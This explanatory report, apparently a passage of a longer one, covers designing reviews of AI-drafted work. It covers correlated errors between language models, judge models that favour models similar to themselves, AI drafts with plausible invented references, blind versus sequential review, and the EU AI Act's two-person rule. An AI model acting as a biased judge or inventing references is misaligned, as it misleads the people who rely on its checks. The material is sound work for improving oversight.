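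Asking people to record their verdicts first can therefore protect them from the AI system's influence while exposing the AI system to theirs. An office can avoid both with a blind parallel review. It gives the AI system the paper without the director's comments, saves the answer, and reveals the two verdicts together before discussing them.

The same precaution makes sense when one AI system checks another's work, since a model that follows a doctor's answer may also follow another model's confident answer. But Everett and colleagues tested only the influence of doctors, and a model trained to please its users may respond differently to text it is told another model wrote. To test this, an office could have the second model check the same papers with and without the first model's verdicts, and count how often seeing those verdicts moved its own towards them. The office would need papers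 with known faults to tell whether the changes were improvements.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Keeping AI reviewers apart works best if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do, using their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

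| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

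Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might choose the same one. The figures therefore don't prove that the models learned the mistake from the same source, though the cause matters little to an office that relies on both models.

This measure also has a limitation in approval chains. If a paper contains a false reference and reviewers can only approve or reject it, the only wrong verdict is to approve, so two reviewers who are both wrong will always agree. The office needs to know how often they are wrong about the same papers.

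Error consistency measures that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain it as the agreement beyond what two independent models would reach by chance. First count the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and call it o. If the models' accuracies are a and b, independent models would have an expected share of

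e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Error consistency is then (o − e) ÷ (1 − e). It is zero if the models' mistakes overlap only by chance, and one if they are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 70% of false references. If they were independent, they would both catch or both miss the same reference 58% of the time. If they actually do so 79% of the time, error consistency is 0.21 ÷ 0.42, or 0.5. The second reviewer then finds only 35% of what the first missed, and the pair finds 80.5%. The nuclear handbook's method gives the same figures for two people with high dependence. When two reviewers are equally accurate, error consistency has the same role as the weight that method puts on certain failure.

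Goel and colleagues developed a more detailed measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer. Suppose one model assigns two answers probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another assigns them 51% and 49%. A measure based only on top choices would record no agreement, although the two models' probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and adds the results, which gives an observed agreement of about 50%. It then averages the observed agreement over all questions and corrects for chance in much the same way as error consistency.

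With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

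Kim and colleagues found that when a judge model shares another model's wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also underrates better models, because it marks their right answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong. An AI reviewer can make either mistake without having seen an earlier verdict.

Both studies used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, so an office would have to measure the overlap between the systems it uses. The least similar pair is not necessarily the best choice. Two models that each catch 95% of faults and have an error consistency of 0.8 jointly miss about 4%. Two weaker models that each catch 70%, with an error consistency of 0.3, jointly miss about 15%. The similar pair is much better, even though adding its second model raises the share of faults caught by only about one percentage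 point.

### Why separate runs can miss the same fault

An office can easily run one model five times in separate conversations, without giving any run the verdicts from the others. The outputs will differ somewhat because language models usually generate text partly at random. But all five runs share the same training, and probably the same instructions and documents. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which changing the instructions and the degree of randomness added little variety to one model's outputs.

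Suppose half of all false references look odd and half look plausible, and each run of a model catches 95% of the odd ones and 5% of the plausible ones. Each run then catches half of all false references on average. Five runs together catch nearly all of the odd ones but only 23% of the plausible ones, or about 61% overall. If each run instead had an even chance of catching any false reference, five runs would together catch about 97%.

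Plausible invented references are hard to catch because every run judges a reference by whether it looks right. If a similar model invented the reference while drafting the paper, it may look especially convincing, with a suitable title, a real journal and an author who works in the field. A model from another company might help, but it may have learned the same patterns for what a reference should look like. Any reviewer, human or AI, can catch the invented reference by searching the journal's own index for the article, which won't be there.

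## Four review designs applied to one AI-drafted report

Suppose a company uses an AI system to draft a 40-page report on whether to open a second warehouse. The draft contains six factual errors, such as a wrong figure for last year's rent, and four reasoning errors, such as counting the same saving twice. A finance manager and an operations manager have to approve the report before the board votes.

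This example is hypothetical. A manager who checks the whole report alone, with the sources to hand, finds 60% of the factual errors and 40% of the reasoning errors. These rates are assumptions chosen to make the designs easy to compare.

### What each design finds

One manager finds an average of 3.6 factual errors and 1.6 reasoning errors, or 5.2 of the ten errors in the report. If both managers review the report blind and miss errors independently, the detection formula from the first section gives a combined detection rate of 84% for factual errors and 64% for reasoning errors.

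In the open sequence, the operations manager sees the finance manager's approval and comments before reviewing the report. We assume this halves the operations manager's chance of finding each remaining error, to 30% for factual errors and 20% for reasoning errors. With distinct duties, the finance manager checks only facts and the operations manager checks only reasoning. We assume this focus raises their detection rates to 80% for factual errors and 60% for reasoning errors.

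| Design | Factual errors found, out of 6 | Errors of reasoning found, out of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.6 (60%) | 1.6 (40%) | 5.2 |
| Blind parallel review | 5.0 (84%) | 2.6 (64%) | 7.6 |
| Open sequential review | 4.3 (72%) | 2.1 (52%) | 6.4 |
| Distinct duties | 4.8 (80%) | 2.4 (60%) | 7.2 |

The designs rank in the same order for both kinds of error, so the ranking would hold even if one reasoning error mattered more than all the wrong figures combined. But the best design, the blind pair, would find all ten errors in only about 6% of such reports.

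The blind design finds more errors than the open one only because of the assumption that seeing the first review halves the second manager's detection rate. If seeing it had no effect, the open pair would also find 7.6 errors. The second inspectors in Cymek's open mammogram experiment did find almost as many targets as people working alone.

The blind figure may also be too high. It depends on the second manager finding 2.4 errors beyond the first manager's 5.2. In the 2026 trial with nurses, the second checker seemed to find only about half as much as independence would predict, although the checks were blind. If the same happened here, the second manager would find 1.2 more errors, and the blind pair would do no better than the open pair in the table.

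### When distinct duties come out ahead

The managers with distinct duties find more errors of both kinds than the blind pair only if the finance manager alone finds more than 84% of the factual errors and the operations manager alone finds more than 64% of the reasoning errors. Those are the shares that the two general readers in the blind pair find together.

To come out ahead on total errors found, the specialists only need to find more than 7.6 between them, so one can make up for the other's misses. If the finance manager finds 80% of the factual errors, the operations manager has to find more than 70% of the reasoning errors. If the operations manager stays at 60%, the finance manager has to find about 87% of the factual errors.

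The table assumes that specialists never notice anything outside their own duty, which is too pessimistic. Students whom Porter and colleagues assigned to look for particular kinds of fault still found about as many faults of other kinds as students without assignments did. The specialists here could notice far less than that and still match the blind pair. They would match it exactly if the operations manager noticed 20% of the factual errors and the finance manager noticed 10% of the errors of reasoning, independently of each other.

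So the company should tell both managers to read the whole report and write down anything that looks wrong, even if each has a main duty. It should also test whether the duties help them catch more errors. A detection rate of 80 per cent is plausible for someone who looks up every figure, but an instruction to "check the reasoning" may not help much unless the manager has a method, such as rebuilding the savings calculation from the original costs.

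### Two reviewers and one AI summary

Forty pages and a folder of sources take a long time to read, so both managers might ask an AI system for a summary and check the report against that. Suppose 30% of the errors of each kind can't be detected from the summary. For example, it may repeat the wrong rent and leave out the table that shows the double-counted saving.

If both managers work blind from this summary, they find 70% of 7.6, or 5.3 errors, barely more than the 5.2 that one manager finds with the sources. However many people use the same summary, they can find at most seven of the ten errors on average. If one manager uses the summary and the other uses the sources, they find 6.9 errors, more than the 6.1 that three managers would find with the summary alone.

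Comparing the managers' lists wouldn't reveal the problem either. When both use the sources, about 60% of the factual errors on the finance manager's list also appear on the operations manager's list. The company could reasonably infer that the operations manager finds 60% of all factual errors and use that rate to estimate how many both missed. When both use the summary, the overlap is still 60%, because it depends only on the errors they can see. Using the same calculation, the company would estimate that the report started with about seven errors and that fewer than two remain, when nearly five actually remain.

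A second AI summary might not help if it comes from a similar model, since models often make the same mistakes. A manager can avoid these shared mistakes by reading the rent in the lease itself.

### Hours, false alarms and disagreements

Suppose each full review takes four hours. In the blind design, the two managers can work on the same afternoon, but they then need perhaps an hour together to combine their lists. The second review and the meeting add six hours of work, and the managers find 2.4 more errors than one would alone, which is 2.5 hours per additional error.

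In the open sequence, the operations manager might take about a fifth less time than the finance manager, as Cymek's second inspectors did. This adds 3.2 hours of work and finds 1.2 more errors, or about 2.7 hours per extra error. The blind design takes about the same time per extra error, but it finds more errors and finishes sooner. Distinct duties take the least time per extra error, with four more hours of work finding two more errors, because the managers have little to reconcile.

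Managers also query correct statements. If each raises two such queries alone, a blind pair might raise about three between them, since the English screening data suggest that independent readers repeat roughly half of one another's false alarms. A needless query about a figure wastes a few minutes if somebody checks the source. It does more harm if the editor trusts the manager and replaces the correct figure with a wrong one.

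In the blind design, an average of 2.8 errors appear on both managers' lists and 4.8 appear on only one. If the company corrected only the errors on both lists, it would fix far fewer than if it had asked one manager and acted on every valid query. Most of the benefit of the second review therefore comes from errors that only one manager listed, so somebody has to check each item on its merits.

Some real errors can still get lost at this stage. Porter and Votta's professional teams failed to record 6.7% of the known faults at their meetings, even though a member had already found them. At that rate, about 0.7 errors would be lost in this report. The company should therefore keep the original lists.

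The company also has to decide who answers for an error that reaches the board. If the managers have distinct duties, the company knows the finance manager should have caught the wrong rent. Separate lists show what each manager found, but not whether a manager who missed an error was careless or unlucky. In an open sequence, the finance manager can say that operations had a chance to catch the error, and the operations manager can say that finance had already approved the page. Whichever design it uses, the company needs one named person who answers for the final text, including the parts an AI system wrote.

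### Separate lists, then a shared discussion

The company can combine the strengths of these designs in one procedure:

1. It freezes the draft and gives both managers the full report and the sources. It holds back any AI-written summary or AI verdict on the draft.
2. Both managers read the whole report. The finance manager also looks up every figure and source, and the operations manager works through each step of the argument.
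3. Each manager records a verdict and a list of errors, with the page and the evidence for each, and names any parts they haven't checked. Neither can change this record later.
4. The company reveals both records at the same time, along with any AI verdict. The managers look at the report again and can add errors, which they label as later additions.
5. They check every item against the source or the argument. They write a reason for each one they drop, and a third person decides any they can't settle.
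6. The named owner of the report revises it, and one of the managers checks the changes.

The fourth step keeps a benefit of open review that a fully blind procedure would lose. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, a comment about an unusual kind of bug helped reviewers find another of the same kind. If the finance manager has found one invented market study, the operations manager may remember another that looked odd. If this second look found a quarter of the about 2.4 errors that remain after two independent reviews, the total found would rise from 7.6 to 8.2. The quarter is a guess, but the discussion can do little harm because the reviewers' first lists are already recorded.

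The managers should also start on different pages. Figures can be checked in any order, so the finance manager can start on page 21 and return to page 1 after page 40, while the operations manager follows the argument from the beginning. The gain is likely to be small. If each manager found 70% of the factual errors in the half they read first and 50% in the other half, starting on different pages would help them find only about 0.1 more errors on average. Still, the change takes almost no extra effort, and the experiments with code reviewers suggest that people give later material less attention.

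If the managers can't work at the same time, they can take turns, as long as the company keeps the first record hidden until the second is complete. The company should also vary who goes first from one report to the next. The person who goes last usually loses time when a draft is late, so varying the order shares that pressure between them. It would also let the company see whether the two managers agree more often in one order than in the other, as some Scottish mammogram readers did.

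The full procedure is probably too much work for a routine update that the board will only note. For most of these updates, the company could use one careful reviewer who has the sources, and keep the full procedure for reports that ask the board to commit money.

### When to show the first review

An open sequence is better when the operations manager has to revise the text as well as judge it, because nobody has to merge two separate rewrites. Chains of editors also did well in Mayer and Heck's experiments. The operations manager should see the finance manager's changes and the reasons for them, to avoid undoing a correction to a figure.

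The second person must also see the first review when the task is to judge that review. A head of finance can't tell from the report alone whether a new manager checks reports properly. The head of finance could pick ten figures that the manager marked as correct, look them up, and discuss any mistakes. This would also help train the manager.

Sometimes the first review shows that a second would be a waste of time. If the finance manager finds that the rent figure is wrong and the case for the warehouse depends on it, the operations manager shouldn't spend four hours on a draft that somebody is about to rewrite. The company can let either manager flag an urgent problem at any point, then start new blind reviews once there is a new draft.

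### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph will require two people to check the output of remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by to a database. The rule doesn't cover reports for a company board.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page bars an organisation from acting on a match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's provider must either build in measures that ensure this or specify measures for the organisation using the system. Since both people must confirm the match, either can stop the action.

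The rule has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers two verifications disproportionate. So police forces aren't automatically exempt, but a government can exempt them by law. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a French-language legal study, criticises this exception. The criticism has some merit, because a false match can do particular harm when it leads to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

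A draft in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) already contained most of this wording. The accompanying note calls the rule the "4-eyes principle" and describes the exception for police and immigration authorities as an extension. The draft didn't yet require the two people to have competence, training and authority. The note also says the definition of remote identification should exclude fingerprint identification systems, so the rule probably wouldn't help someone in Brandon Mayfield's position.

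The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Systems already on the market by then come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. New units of an existing model are also exempt on this basis, so a shopping centre could install an old model in 2028 without having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

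### Whether "separately" means blind

The Act doesn't define "separately", and Article 14 doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first verdict. The word must add something to "at least two", and the most natural reading is that each person must do their own verification. Two officials who look at the screen together and press one button wouldn't satisfy that, but an official who sees a colleague's confirmation and then compares the faces again probably would.

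*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this looser reading. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. These provisions allow blind verification but suggest that the Act doesn't require it.

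A reasonable argument for the stricter reading is that Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A second person who confirms a match because a colleague did adds little protection against that tendency. Still, drafters who wanted the first verdict hidden could easily have said so, and the evidence from other fields is too mixed to show that a two-person rule is pointless when the second person sees the first verdict.

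Even if the two people never see each other's verdicts, they both know the system has declared a match, because they are verifying that match. They may also look at the same blurred image beside the same photograph. An organisation could reduce this shared influence by mixing in pairs of faces that don't match, as some fingerprint specialists have proposed for their own work.

The Commission may settle the meaning of "separately" in guidance. The Act requires it to issue guidelines on several articles, including Article 14. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the May 2026 draft guidelines cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will follow.

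Whatever the guidelines require, two confirmations in a log are weak evidence of two independent checks. Suppose each person would reject 80% of false matches when working alone. If they work independently, both will confirm 4% of false matches. That figure rises to 12% if the first verdict halves the second person's chance of rejecting a false match, and to 20% if the second person always agrees with the first. The log shows two confirmations for these matches in all three cases. Signatures at the Sydney hospital were similarly poor evidence of independent checks.

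*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would count the log entries. An experiment could feed false matches into the system and count how many get two confirmations. An easier improvement would be to log whether the second person could see the first verdict. An inspector could then at least compare how often second reviewers disagreed when they could see it and when they couldn't.
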